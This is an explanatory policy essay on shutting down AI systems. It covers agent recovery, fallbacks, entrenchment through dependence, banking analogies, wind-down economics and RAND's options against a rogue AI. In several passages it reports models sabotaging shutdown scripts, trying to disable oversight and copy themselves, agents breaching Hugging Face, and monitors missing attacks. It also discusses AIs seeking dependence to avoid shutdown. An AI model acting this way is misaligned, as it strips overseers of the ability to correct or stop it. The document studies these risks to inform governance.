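Suppose an agent is paying 200 suppliers' invoices. For each one, it locks the record so that nobody else can edit it, checks the supplier's bank details, tells the bank to pay, marks the invoice as paid and releases the lock. It has set invoice 87 aside because the bank details looked fraudulent. The provider then withdraws the model just after the bank has paid invoice 120, before the agent has recorded the payment. This causes three problems:

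- The transaction is half finished. The bank has paid invoice 120, but the company's records show it as unpaid.
- The lock is still in place, so staff can't correct the record.
- The agent's context has gone. Its reason for setting aside invoice 87 existed only in the text it was working from, so whoever takes over sees an ordinary unpaid invoice.

A replacement that simply carried on would pay invoice 120 twice and might send the money for invoice 87 to a thief. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security analysis that produced similar errors in tests of five agent frameworks. Problems with saving and restoring an agent's state led to a double payment, let malware bypass a check, and caused an agent to forward mail without authorisation.

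A *checkpoint* is a saved record of progress from which work can resume. If the agent saves one after every invoice, and notes in it why it held invoice 87, then stopping the agent loses at most one invoice's work. A different model or a person must be able to read the record, because the original agent may never run again.

A *repeatable operation* has the same effect whether it happens once or several times. The agent labels the payment for invoice 120 with a unique number, and the bank keeps a list of the numbers it has processed. If the replacement sends the same number again, the bank returns the original receipt instead of paying again. The replacement must reuse the old number, because the bank would treat a new one as a new payment. *Agent libOS* (2026) points out that the agent's own log is not enough to prevent a duplicate. The log may show that the agent sent the instruction, but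 not whether the bank acted on it.

A *compensating action* offsets a step that nobody can simply undo. If the company cancels the run, it might ask suppliers to return the money or deduct it from their next invoices. Business software often pairs each step with a compensating action and carries out these actions in reverse order after a failure.

Some actions have no adequate remedy. A company can send a supplier a correction after a mistaken email, but it can't make the supplier forget what the email revealed. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes classifying actions in advance and requiring explicit permission for those that can't be remedied.

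Ordinary software should keep the list of compensating actions and carry them out, because the model would be unavailable after a shutdown. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that language models can make mistakes when they have to work out how to reverse earlier steps.

With these measures in place, recovering from the interrupted payment run is fairly simple:

| Invoices | State when the agent stopped | What happens next |
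|---|---|---|
| 1–119, except 87 | Paid and recorded | Nothing |
| 87 | On hold, with the reason saved | A person checks the bank details |
| 120 | Paid but not recorded | The lock expires, and the replacement resends the payment under the same number, gets the original receipt and records it |
| 121–200 | Not started | The replacement or staff pay them |

The company could also hold back every payment until the agent has prepared all 200. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system like this, which releases an agent's outside actions only after checking the whole task. If the agent stops early, no payments will have gone out. However, suppliers wait longer, and the method is less useful when each step depends on the real result of the previous one, as when an agent negotiates by email.

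Recovery is harder if the provider stopped the model because it was misbehaving. The checkpoints then contain notes from an untrusted agent, perhaps including a false statement that a manager approved new bank details. Staff need a checkpoint from before the misbehavior started, but they may not know when that was. Restoring an old state can also bring back permissions that somebody has since revoked, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* covers as a type of attack.

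Few research systems deal with any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Commercial products may do better, since they can build on payment software that already blocks duplicates. A provider can also prevent many of these problems by letting each agent finish the invoice it is working on. This might take ten seconds, a delay that matters little unless the provider fears what the agents would do in that time.

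### Who gets the remaining capacity

Saving an agent's progress helps only if another system has room to take over its work. Suppose three providers carry 40, 35 and 25 units of demand, and each can take 20% more than it carries now. If the largest stops, the other two can absorb 7 and 5 units, leaving 28 of the 40 unserved. To absorb all 40, they would need room for 67% more demand than they carry now.

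Now suppose that 10 of the 40 displaced units are essential because they come from users such as emergency departments and power companies. The remaining providers have room for all 10, but only if somebody gives them priority. If the providers accept requests as they arrive, about 30% of both essential and nonessential units will get through. Seven essential units will then go unserved while less urgent work, such as drafting birthday speeches, takes up nine.

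Someone therefore has to decide in advance whom to serve. The provider that stops can rank its own customers, but it can't make a rival accept them. The rival may have no contract with these customers and no quick way to check which of them are hospitals. A hospital can solve this for itself by paying the rival to reserve capacity. For critical infrastructure, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a government body such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, could coordinate the switch to fallbacks. Auctioning the spare capacity would be fast but would favour the richest customers over those with the most urgent need.

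If 15 units were essential, 3 would not fit even with perfect priorities. The two remaining providers could make room by cutting their existing traffic by 5%. That would inconvenience customers who had never used the withdrawn model, so contracts would need to allow for it.

The shortage may disappear if the largest provider withdraws only one model and keeps its machines running. It can then move all 40 units to an older model on the same hardware, provided that the older model needs no more computing power. An earlier model from the same provider is therefore often the fallback with the most spare capacity, but it is also the most likely to share the original problem.

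### When the fallback fails too

A common-cause failure stops the fallback along with the main model. Providers often build successive models from similar data and methods, so a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may work on another. In the hijacking example, the company checks whether an earlier model might behave the same way before bringing it back.

Theft creates a similar problem. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Thieves can also study the weights to find attacks that work on related versions. If they still have access to the provider's systems, they may be able to tamper with the replacement.

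A rival's model avoids some of these risks, but it may not be fully independent. Most AI deployments run on large clusters owned by cloud companies, according to O'Brien and colleagues, so two competing providers may rely on the same cloud or even the same building.

Dangers can also spread between companies. In the airborne rabies scenario, attackers use one company's leaked model to find ways past another company's filters, and officials then discuss whether other models must come off the market. In the hijacking scenario, the provider urges the whole industry to deny internet access to any existing model that took more than 70% as much computing to train as its own. An operator whose fallback was a rival's web-browsing agent could lose it soon after losing the original.

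The best fallback therefore depends on why the main model stopped:

| Reason for the stop | Earlier model from the same provider | Rival's model | Simple software or people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault in the newest version only | Works | Works | Works |
| A danger common to all powerful models | Works only if it is much weaker | Probably fails | Works |
| Intruders in the provider's systems | Doubtful | Works if the companies share no systems | Works |
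| A halted data centre | Works only from another site | Works only from another site | Works unless the software runs there |
| A government order against the provider | Depends on the order | Usually works | Works |

The last column looks best, but simple software can do only part of the job, and people can take over only if enough of them are on duty and have kept up their skills.

A fallback can lose most of its benefit if the same cause can disable both it and the main service, as with two redundant channels in a machine. An operator can accept that risk for work that can wait, but work that can't wait should have at least one fallback that shares nothing essential with the main service. That fallback should use a different family of models, or no AI at all, and should not depend on the same provider, cloud company, login system or software vendor.

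### Testing a fallback

Operators can begin by tracing what both services depend on, although they may need their software vendor to tell them. They can then test the fallback by switching things off, preferably in a copy of the system that handles no real patients or payments:

- Block the main model, and time how long the fallback takes to start and how long staff take to notice.
- Block everything else that the main provider and its cloud company supply, including logins and monitoring. A fallback that passed the first test may fail this one.
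- Run the fallback at the load of the busiest hour.
- Give it old cases with known outcomes. A hospital could replay a month of triage notes and count the urgent patients that the fallback ranked too low.
- Keep it running for as long as a real stop might last. Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks.

Before moving customers to an older model, providers should also check whether the attack or fault that forced the withdrawal affects that model too.

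*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends having a tested procedure for returning to an earlier version. Besides the old prompt, the operator may need the earlier settings, the right versions of connected tools, instructions for redirecting traffic and a way to make the agent's saved memory work with the older version.

Any of these tests can go out of date when somebody changes a model, a prompt or a supplier. One remedy is to send a small share of routine work through the fallback all the time. A hospital that sent copies of 2% of its triage notes to a rival supplier's model every day would soon notice a broken connection. It would also already be that supplier's customer when an emergency came.

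## Can dependence make a dangerous AI system too costly to stop?

If officials must weigh disruption before ordering a system shut down, every organisation that starts relying on it makes shutting it down harder to justify. A provider could then protect itself from regulators by making its system indispensable, and the most widely used systems would be the hardest to stop, however dangerous they were.

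Suppose an official believes that a model has a 1% chance of causing an accident next month that would kill 1,000 people, or 10 expected deaths. Suppose also that abruptly shutting it down would cause 0.1 expected deaths at each hospital that relies on it. If 50 hospitals rely on it, a shutdown would cause 5 expected deaths, so the official should stop the model. If 200 do, a shutdown would cause 20, so the official should leave it running, even though it is no safer. A fallback that prevented 90% of the harm at each of the 200 hospitals would reduce the expected deaths from a shutdown to 2, making a shutdown the better choice again.

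A model's danger can also grow with use. A model that recommends wrong doses does more harm with each hospital that adopts it, so the case for stopping it gets stronger too. The worry that dependence will make a dangerous model too hard to stop applies best to dangers that fall on people who don't rely on it. For example, a model that helps someone build a weapon doesn't become more dangerous when another hospital uses it to sort patients.

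Nobody in the example acts in bad faith. The official chooses correctly, given that 200 hospitals depend on the model. The hospitals made the mistake earlier, when they adopted it without a fallback. But if officials exempt operators that can't cope with a shutdown, a hospital that pays for a fallback loses its best argument for an exemption.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares a future economy run by AI to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense losses, and predicts that the losses from a shutdown will grow as reliance deepens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that an organisation may keep both the legal authority to stop a system and physical access to it, yet find stopping it increasingly hard because it has no workable alternative. A stop mandate protects that authority and access without giving the organisation an alternative to the system.

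### Six reasons a system can be hard to unplug

British foreign ministry officials once asked the AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut whether they could simply unplug an AI that became too dangerous. Sourbut's answer, *Can't we just unplug it?*, lists six properties that make a system "un-unpluggable":

| Property | Why the system is hard to stop |
|---|---|
| Rapidity | It becomes powerful before anyone can react |
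| Imperceptibility | Nobody notices its power, or the harm it does, until too late |
| Robustness | It has no single point of failure |
| Dependence | People benefit from it and would suffer if it stopped |
| Defence | It acts against people who try to stop it, or deters them from trying |
| Expansionism | It copies itself or grows faster than people can remove it |

Dependence can keep an AI system running even when its off switch works, which distinguishes it from robustness and defence. A robust system keeps running after somebody cuts its power, and a system that defends itself might attack whoever tries to cut it. People who depend on a system can stop it but may decide not to, or may disagree about whether they should. Sourbut points out that those who would lose a livelihood or a comfort have a reason to oppose the shutdown, which raises the question of who "we" refers to in "can't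 we just unplug it?"

Robustness and dependence also call for different remedies. Sourbut finds it unclear how to counter robustness, but suggests dealing with dependence by avoiding reliance on powerful, unproven systems or by preparing to relieve the harm of stopping them. Testing the switch, as the British amendment NC12 would require, does not help with dependence.

Dependence can also make an AI system harder to stop by force. For example, hospitals that need uninterrupted service will press a provider to run its model at several sites.

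### Would an AI system seek dependence?

Sourbut argues that developers competing for customers have a clear incentive to create dependence. A more speculative argument is that the AI itself may have a motive to create it. According to the theory of *instrumental convergence*, an agent can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running, so agents with very different goals would all tend to avoid shutdown. An AI could do this by becoming so useful that nobody wanted to shut it down. For instance, it might encourage a hospital to give up its paper list.

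*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies two gaps in the theory. An agent's goals might include respect for human preferences, which could outweigh self-preservation. And even if many agents would avoid shutdown in many situations, they might not do so in ways that lead to catastrophe.

In 2025 the research group Palisade found that some OpenAI models sabotaged a script meant to shut them down during a test. Tampering with a script takes a few seconds, but an AI that set out to make others depend on it would have to follow a long plan and keep it hidden. No experiment appears to have shown an AI doing that, so the idea that an AI would deliberately entrench itself is still conjecture.

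Entrenchment without any such plan is easier to observe. The Pentagon kept using Claude in a war after declaring its maker a risk, and users campaigned to keep GPT-4o when OpenAI retired it. Sourbut expected emotional dependence to create as much pressure against unplugging AI as economic dependence would. Companies may even create such attachment by accident, if they train a model on its users' approval and it becomes a companion that users will defend. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI gains any.

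There is no public example of officials leaving a catastrophically dangerous AI running because too many people needed it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, legal authority or technical capacity was missing. This suggests that dependence has not yet been a common obstacle, but the evidence is weak because incident reports may not record why somebody decided to leave a system on.

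### What banks gained from being too big to fail

Governments have faced this problem for decades with banks. If a large bank fails, other firms may be unable to pay their staff and suppliers, so officials are tempted to rescue it. The expectation of a rescue creates *moral hazard*, meaning that people take more risk when somebody else will bear part of the loss.

After the 1984 rescue of the American bank Continental Illinois, a senior regulator told Congress that the government would not let the country's eleven largest banks fail. The economists Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw found that the share prices of banks thought to be covered then rose, while those of other banks fell. Investors evidently thought that being too big to fail made a bank more valuable.

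Some banks may even have paid to reach that size. Elijah Brewer and Julapa Jagtiani studied American bank mergers between 1991 and 2004, including eight that took the buyer above $100 billion in assets, a common threshold for being too big to fail. They estimated that the buyers paid at least $15 billion extra in those eight deals. The buyers may have expected larger savings from larger mergers, so that figure may overstate what they paid to become too big to fail.

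*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) suggested that regulators hold the most important AI developers to stricter rules, as they do systemically important banks. It also raised the question of whether some critical systems should use foundation models at all.

Nobody has measured an equivalent benefit for AI companies, and measuring one would be hard because a company that wants protection would behave much like one that only wants customers. But Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* describes a political argument that the industry's supporters can already make, which is to ask a wavering president whether he wants to preside over a stock market crash. This argument concerns investors' losses rather than patients or payments, so a technical fallback would not address it.

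*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses a related problem called *charity hazard*, in which companies buy too little insurance because they expect the government to step in after a disaster. But it notes that a serious AI accident might provoke a regulatory backlash instead of a bailout. A company that expected the backlash would have a reason to be careful.

### Planning a bank's failure in advance

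After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress tried to convince people that the government could let large banks fail. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest ones to write a *resolution plan*, or "living will", for going through bankruptcy quickly and in an orderly way. A bank must work out which of its units provide essential services, what those units need from the rest of the company, and how to keep them going or sell them.

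Regulators can reject a bank's plan and, if the bank doesn't fix it, restrict its growth, require it to hold more capital and eventually make it sell parts of its business. In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks. When Wells Fargo failed to correct its plan in time, the agencies barred it from certain kinds of expansion for about four months. By contrast, SB 1047 would have required developers to describe in a safety protocol when they would shut a model down, but not to show that customers could manage afterwards.

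Dodd-Frank also delays the sudden ending of *derivatives*, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. When a company goes bankrupt, most creditors have to wait, but those who hold derivatives can usually end the contracts at once and claim what they are owed. Lehman Brothers had more than 900,000 derivatives contracts when it failed in 2008, and the other parties ended most of them within about two months. They did this to protect themselves, but ending so many contracts so quickly made an orderly sale of them impossible.

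Under Dodd-Frank's emergency procedure, the FDIC takes over the failing company, and the holders of its derivatives must wait until 5 pm on the next business day before ending contracts because of the takeover. If the FDIC steps in on a Friday evening, it has until Monday afternoon. In that time it can transfer the contracts to a healthy firm or a temporary company, after which the holders can no longer end them because of the failure. The FDIC must transfer all of a holder's contracts or none, so it can't keep only the profitable ones.

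An AI provider could expand its list of essential customers into a similar plan, but the delay is harder to copy. A failed bank can keep honouring its contracts for one more weekend because doing so causes little damage. The same would be true of an AI provider that had merely run out of money. If the model itself is dangerous, however, honouring its contracts over the weekend would prolong the danger.

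### The bank failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. It did not have to file a living will under Dodd-Frank, because Congress had exempted banks of its size in 2018. It had submitted its first such plan under a separate FDIC rule only about three months before it failed.

Most of the bank's deposits were above the $250,000 government insurance limit, and many belonged to start-ups that needed the money to pay their staff. Over the weekend, officials guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which failed two days after it. Shareholders still lost their investments, and senior managers lost their jobs.

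Rescuing a company's customers but not the company reduces moral hazard for its owners. A government could do this with AI by helping hospitals switch to another service while leaving the provider to bear its losses. But this creates moral hazard for the customers. If they expect the government to protect them, bank depositors have less reason to check where they put their money, and hospitals have less reason to check that they have a fallback.

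Credit Suisse was a harder test because it was one of the world's most important banks and did have a resolution plan. When it neared collapse that same month, the Swiss authorities set the plan aside, fearing that using it would spread panic. Instead, they used emergency powers to arrange a takeover by UBS and promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. That October, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators from major economies, concluded that the plan had been a workable alternative.

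This supports the worry about entrenchment. Thirteen years after Dodd-Frank, officials who had a plan available still chose the course that seemed less disruptive, which left Switzerland with one even larger bank. An American rescue had the same effect in May, when JPMorgan Chase, already the country's largest bank, bought the failed First Republic. Nobody knows whether the Swiss plan would have worked, and the authorities may have been right not to try it that weekend.

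In a 2021 evaluation of the reforms, the Financial Stability Board found that measures of moral hazard had improved since the crisis, although gaps remained. But no American government has ever used Dodd-Frank's emergency procedure, so its delay on ending derivatives contracts is untested. In June 2024, regulators found weaknesses in the living wills of four of the largest banks, all in the plans for winding down derivatives.

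### Rules that make customers plan their exit

Living wills require the company that might fail to prepare, but financial regulators also require its customers to prepare. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and investment firms since January 2025. A firm that relies on a supplier's technology for a critical function must have an *exit strategy*, a plan for leaving that supplier without interrupting its own business.

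According to the compliance company SureCloud, these strategies must be documented, comprehensive and tested. If a firm can't replace a supplier quickly, it has to say so and put controls in place for as long as it remains dependent. DORA also requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service. That would help if a provider retired a model for commercial reasons, but not if a government ordered an immediate withdrawal, because a contract can't oblige a company to break the law.

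The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks and insurers, expects firms to prepare for both a planned exit from a supplier and a *stressed exit*, in which the supplier fails or abruptly stops service. It expects them to test their exit plans where possible but lets them choose how to exit. A bank may move the work to another supplier or bring it in-house, as long as its important services continue.

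These rules are much closer to the fallback duty in Montana's original bill than to SB 1047 or the Kill Switch Act, because they bind the organisation that knows its own work. They also directly weaken entrenchment, because an official who knows that banks have working exit plans can order a shutdown with less disruption.

Many of the plans may not work yet. In *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (March 2026), a collection from the European financial think tank Eurofi, a banking supervisor describes pressing banks to close remaining gaps in their supplier and continuity planning, and checking on them through on-site inspections. DORA and the British rules also cover only finance, so a hospital or an electricity company that uses the same model has no duty under either.

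### Have supervisors applied these rules to AI companies?

So far, financial supervisors have mostly dealt with AI companies indirectly, through their customers. *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, describes a statement that the EU's three financial supervisors issued on 31 July. The supervisors encouraged financial firms to keep an inventory of their technology, including AI components, to assess how those components depend on one another, and to prepare for several systems failing together. The statement creates no new legal duties for AI companies, but Goodwin expects banks to ask these companies more detailed questions about continuity and subcontractors.

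Hodge (2026) reports in *EU banking regulator issues new TPRM guidelines for large banks, FS firms* that the regulator issued guidelines in the autumn for when a supplier can't continue providing a critical service. In November, the European Central Bank recommended that financial firms map their dependence on AI and cloud companies and plan fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*.

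DORA also lets supervisors directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical. They consider how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are, how concentrated reliance on it is and how easily customers could replace it, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025). Financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, which the supervisors used to designate 19 companies as critical in November 2025. AI providers lack a record of who depends on them, and these registers are closer to one than anything in health care or energy.

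The 19 include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated, without setting a timetable, that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

Britain has moved in a similar order. Parliament's Treasury Committee demanded that the government designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, and criticised the finance ministry in April for not committing to it, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Four cloud companies came under the regime in July. Five more joined them in November, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical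 third parties* (2026). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer.

The delay may be reasonable. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told the committee that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would threaten the whole system. Breeden also warned that the risk could grow rapidly.

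Designation could help entrench AI companies. One of the officials in Paris said AI companies had expressed interest in joining DORA's oversight regime. They may want to reassure banks that prefer supervised suppliers. But an official list of companies that finance can't do without might also show investors which ones a government would hesitate to shut down, as the regulator's remarks did in 1984. Both regimes leave financial firms responsible for managing their own suppliers, which should limit this effect.

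A second difficulty is that supervisors designate a company mainly to prevent interruptions to its service. A provider could satisfy them by spreading its model across more data centres, which increases what Sourbut calls robustness. Under a regime designed for shutdowns, supervisors would also check whether the provider could stop a model quickly and whether its customers would cope. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI systems. None fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve during it or when the system may resume.

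### Are AI services easy to replace?

One objection to the worry about entrenchment is that most AI services have substitutes. Several companies sell capable language models, and many programs can switch between them. Users of Fable 5 could move to an older model the same night. If users can generally switch this easily, shutting down a system does little harm, and their dependence on it gives its provider little protection against a shutdown.

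The reply is sound for much everyday work, such as drafting letters or summarising reports, but weaker for financial firms' important services. The Bank of England and another regulator run a consortium on AI in finance, and one of its working groups surveyed members' professional contacts about concentration. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that the group found limited alternatives among suppliers of models and computing power. The minutes give no figures, and the members' contacts may not represent the industry.

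The group also reported that firms rely more on AI accessed through other companies' software than on models they host themselves. This makes switching models harder, because a bank that buys a finished product has to wait for the vendor to replace the model inside it.

Having many AI tools does not protect against the withdrawal of a model they all share, because the withdrawal is a common-cause failure. If a bank's 100 AI agents all use one model, the bank loses all of them when that model becomes unavailable, and adding 900 more agents on the same model would not prevent this. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves a general version of this result, showing that the expected loss in the worst cases has a floor that remains however many agents are added.

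*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) makes the same point about whole industries, where firms can each make a reasonable choice of supplier and become vulnerable together. Changing supplier is also much easier for one firm than for all of them at once, because the remaining suppliers may not have enough spare capacity for all of them.

Exit plans have the same weakness. Forty banks might each name the same rival as their alternative, and every plan could pass inspection even though the rival has room for only ten of them. DORA's registers show which suppliers firms use now. To find out whether the plans could all be carried out at once, supervisors would also need to ask each firm which supplier it would switch to, and ask those suppliers how many new customers they could take in a day.

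## Should the law demand an immediate stop or a gradual one?

Some organisations will not be ready when an order to shut down an AI system arrives, even if they have good exit plans. A law can give them time to prepare, but the danger that prompted the order continues in the meantime.

### Putting a price on waiting

Suppose a dangerous system does h dollars of harm for every hour it keeps running, and stopping it with no warning would cause disruption worth D dollars. A wind-down period of T hours lets hospitals and firms prepare, so a longer one leaves less disruption. If the disruption shrinks by the same proportion every hour, then:

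total harm = h × T + D × e^(−T/τ)

Here h × T is the harm the system does before it stops, and the rest is the disruption that remains when it stops. τ (tau) measures how quickly people can prepare. After τ hours of warning, about 37% of the disruption remains, and after 2τ hours, about 14%.

Waiting a little longer makes sense only while it prevents more disruption than the harm it allows. The best wind-down period is therefore:

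T = τ × ln(D / (h × τ))

where ln is the natural logarithm. If D is no larger than h × τ, waiting costs more than it saves from the start, and the best wind-down period is zero.

The table uses D = $500 million and τ = 6 hours. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Wind-down period | Total harm at $10 million an hour | Total harm at $100 million an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $500 million |
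| 1 hour | $433 million | $523 million |
| 6 hours | $244 million | $784 million |
| 12.7 hours | $187 million | $1,330 million |
| 24 hours | $249 million | $2,409 million |

If keeping the system running causes $10 million of harm an hour, waiting about 12.7 hours to stop it is the best choice and does much less harm than stopping at once. Immediate shutdown becomes the better choice at about $83 million an hour, so the system should stop at once if the harm is $100 million an hour. A law that set one wind-down period for every emergency would therefore often be badly wrong.

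A very short warning prevents little disruption. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its June order against Fable 5. In the example, 90 minutes would prevent about 22% of the disruption, and only if dependent operators were told when the 90 minutes began.

Preparation changes the result more than timing does. If tested fallbacks cut D, the harm from an immediate stop, from $500 million to $50 million, then stopping immediately becomes the best choice even when the running system causes $10 million of harm an hour. Total harm falls from $187 million to $50 million. Legislators can therefore reduce the conflict between stopping quickly and stopping gently, but only if they act before an emergency.

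### What the formula leaves out

Officials will not know h, but they need only its average value to calculate the expected total with the formula. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system is harmless and a 10% chance that it is doing $1 billion of damage an hour. The average is $100 million an hour, so officials should stop the system immediately even though the alarm is probably false.

Estimating that average is much harder. In *Infinite Potential*, the American research organisation RAND describes an exercise it ran in which participants acted as senior national security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible for the attack emerged as a key need. Officials who can't tell which system is attacking can't estimate the harm of leaving any particular one on.

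Monitoring also misses things. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor missed 20 of them every time and reliably caught only eight. A system may therefore have been doing harm for some time before the first alarm. Better monitoring would leave more time for a gradual response. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face.

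The harm may also grow. If it starts at $10 million an hour but doubles every two hours, as it might if an AI were copying itself, the best wind-down period drops from 12.7 hours to about 4.1. If an official assumed the harm was constant and waited 12.7 hours, the total harm would be about $2.4 billion, nearly five times as much as with an immediate stop. With these numbers, the opposite mistake is less expensive, since stopping immediately when the harm is constant costs $313 million more than the best wind-down would.

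Some losses are irreversible. A 1 in 10,000 chance each hour of a disaster costing $1 trillion adds $100 million an hour to h, enough to justify stopping at once. If the disaster were human extinction, no dollar figure would be adequate, but treating the loss as infinite would justify shutting down anything on the slightest suspicion.

The formula also oversimplifies disruption. A hospital may gain almost nothing from three hours' warning in the middle of the night, but a great deal from a fourth hour if the morning shift arrives by then. A government department that needs months to retrain its staff gains little from 12 hours' warning. D also depends on how long the system stays off, which the people ordering the shutdown may not know.

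Finally, the formula adds the two kinds of harm together as if it didn't matter who suffered them. The people a rogue system would injure may have no connection with the patients who would suffer if the system stopped.

### When a warning makes the danger worse

A wind-down period also gives advance notice to people who want to misuse the system. Criminals who know when a model will be shut down have a reason to use it as much as they can before then, or to try to steal its weights.

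An AI given notice of a shutdown might also try to prevent it. In a statement published by Congressman Ted Lieu, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, says that advanced models in controlled tests tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid shutdown. These attempts are a good reason not to give notice to a system that is already resisting control, though they do not show that an AI could escape a real provider.

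Keeping the warning from the AI could be difficult. In the op-ed *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) notes that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had been messaging one another about vulnerabilities and successful attacks. A warning that reached one such agent could reach the others. Many companies also let AI agents read their email, so a notice to customers might go straight to the system the provider planned to stop.

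In the earlier example, at $10 million an hour, the ideal wind-down saves $313 million compared with an immediate stop. If giving notice creates more than about a 6% chance of a further $5 billion loss, the expected loss exceeds that saving.

A provider can sometimes avoid the problem by removing the dangerous function before it warns anyone. For example, it might cut agents off from the internet and block new accounts, then call the hospitals that still use the model to read notes. This works only if the danger comes from a function the provider can separate from the rest. If staff no longer trust the controls that keep that function separate, they have to shut everything down.

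### False alarms

A shutdown prompted by a false alarm causes disruption without preventing any harm. Several critics believe this happened in June. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the Washington think tank R Street Institute, argues that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching and that finding one in an AI model isn't a national security crisis. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a commentary in Transformer by a supporter of AI oversight, says the order did not improve safety and asks what evidence officials acted on.

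Three days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026) judged in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government's legal authority was plausible but the facts were "murky". Facts are normally unclear early in an emergency, and waiting for certainty may take too long, so officials have a reason to prefer a measure they can reverse quickly.

Suppose a one-hour pause would cost $5 million in disruption and prevent $100 million of harm if the alarm were real. The pause is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real is more than 5%. If a full shutdown with a slow restart would cost $500 million in disruption and prevent $1 billion of harm, the chance would have to be more than 50%. OpenAI requires staff to pause an agent unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. That rule fits this reasoning because an agent's work is usually easy to resume.

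A measure that the provider can easily reverse may still do permanent harm to somebody else. If patient-sorting software pauses for an hour, switching it back on doesn't help a patient who deteriorated in the meantime. The provider should therefore make even a brief pause easy to notice.

H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, helps keep a shutdown reversible. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives requires a company that receives an emergency order to preserve the model's weights and operating records. Deleting the model would make a mistaken order permanent, although preserved weights can still be stolen.

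Someone could also deliberately cause a false alarm or take over the switch. The CyberScoop op-ed *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, a device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. The chip encrypted calls but gave the government a way in, and within a year researchers found a flaw that let others exploit it. The op-ed warns that kill switches would similarly build a point of failure into AI that banks, power grids and water systems will depend on.

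The comparison is weaker than it looks because, as the op-ed concedes, the Clipper Chip endangered the privacy of messages, whereas a kill switch affects whether a service is available. Providers can already withdraw their models, as Anthropic did, so attackers who gained enough control of a provider's systems could do the same without any new law. H.R. 9917 would have officials send an order to the company, but wouldn't give them direct control over the shutdown. The warning applies better to laws that require new shutdown equipment and communication channels in data centres, as the proposed British amendment would.

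### When the danger has already spread

The best argument against a long wind-down is what governments would have to do if a dangerous AI escaped during it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study (Vermeer, 2025), examines three actions the United States might take quickly and alone against an AI that poses an imminent, catastrophic threat and has spread, or is likely to spread, around the world.

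One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. The electromagnetic pulse from each explosion could damage electronics on the ground, but it would be close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, so the computers in a data centre might survive while the electricity grid failed. Vermeer adds that humanity might then need the computers and power it had destroyed to fight whatever was left of the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

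Another is to shut down the internet. Banks, emergency services, traffic control and industrial equipment all rely on it, so the harm would be enormous. It would also be very hard to do:

- Officials could order the large network companies to stop directing traffic to one another. They would have to control nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably outside the United States.
- They could disable the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them based in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would continue for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
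- They could disconnect cables and the buildings where networks meet. There are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over 1,000 such buildings. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest buildings and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private networks would still work.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove every copy of it without using the internet.

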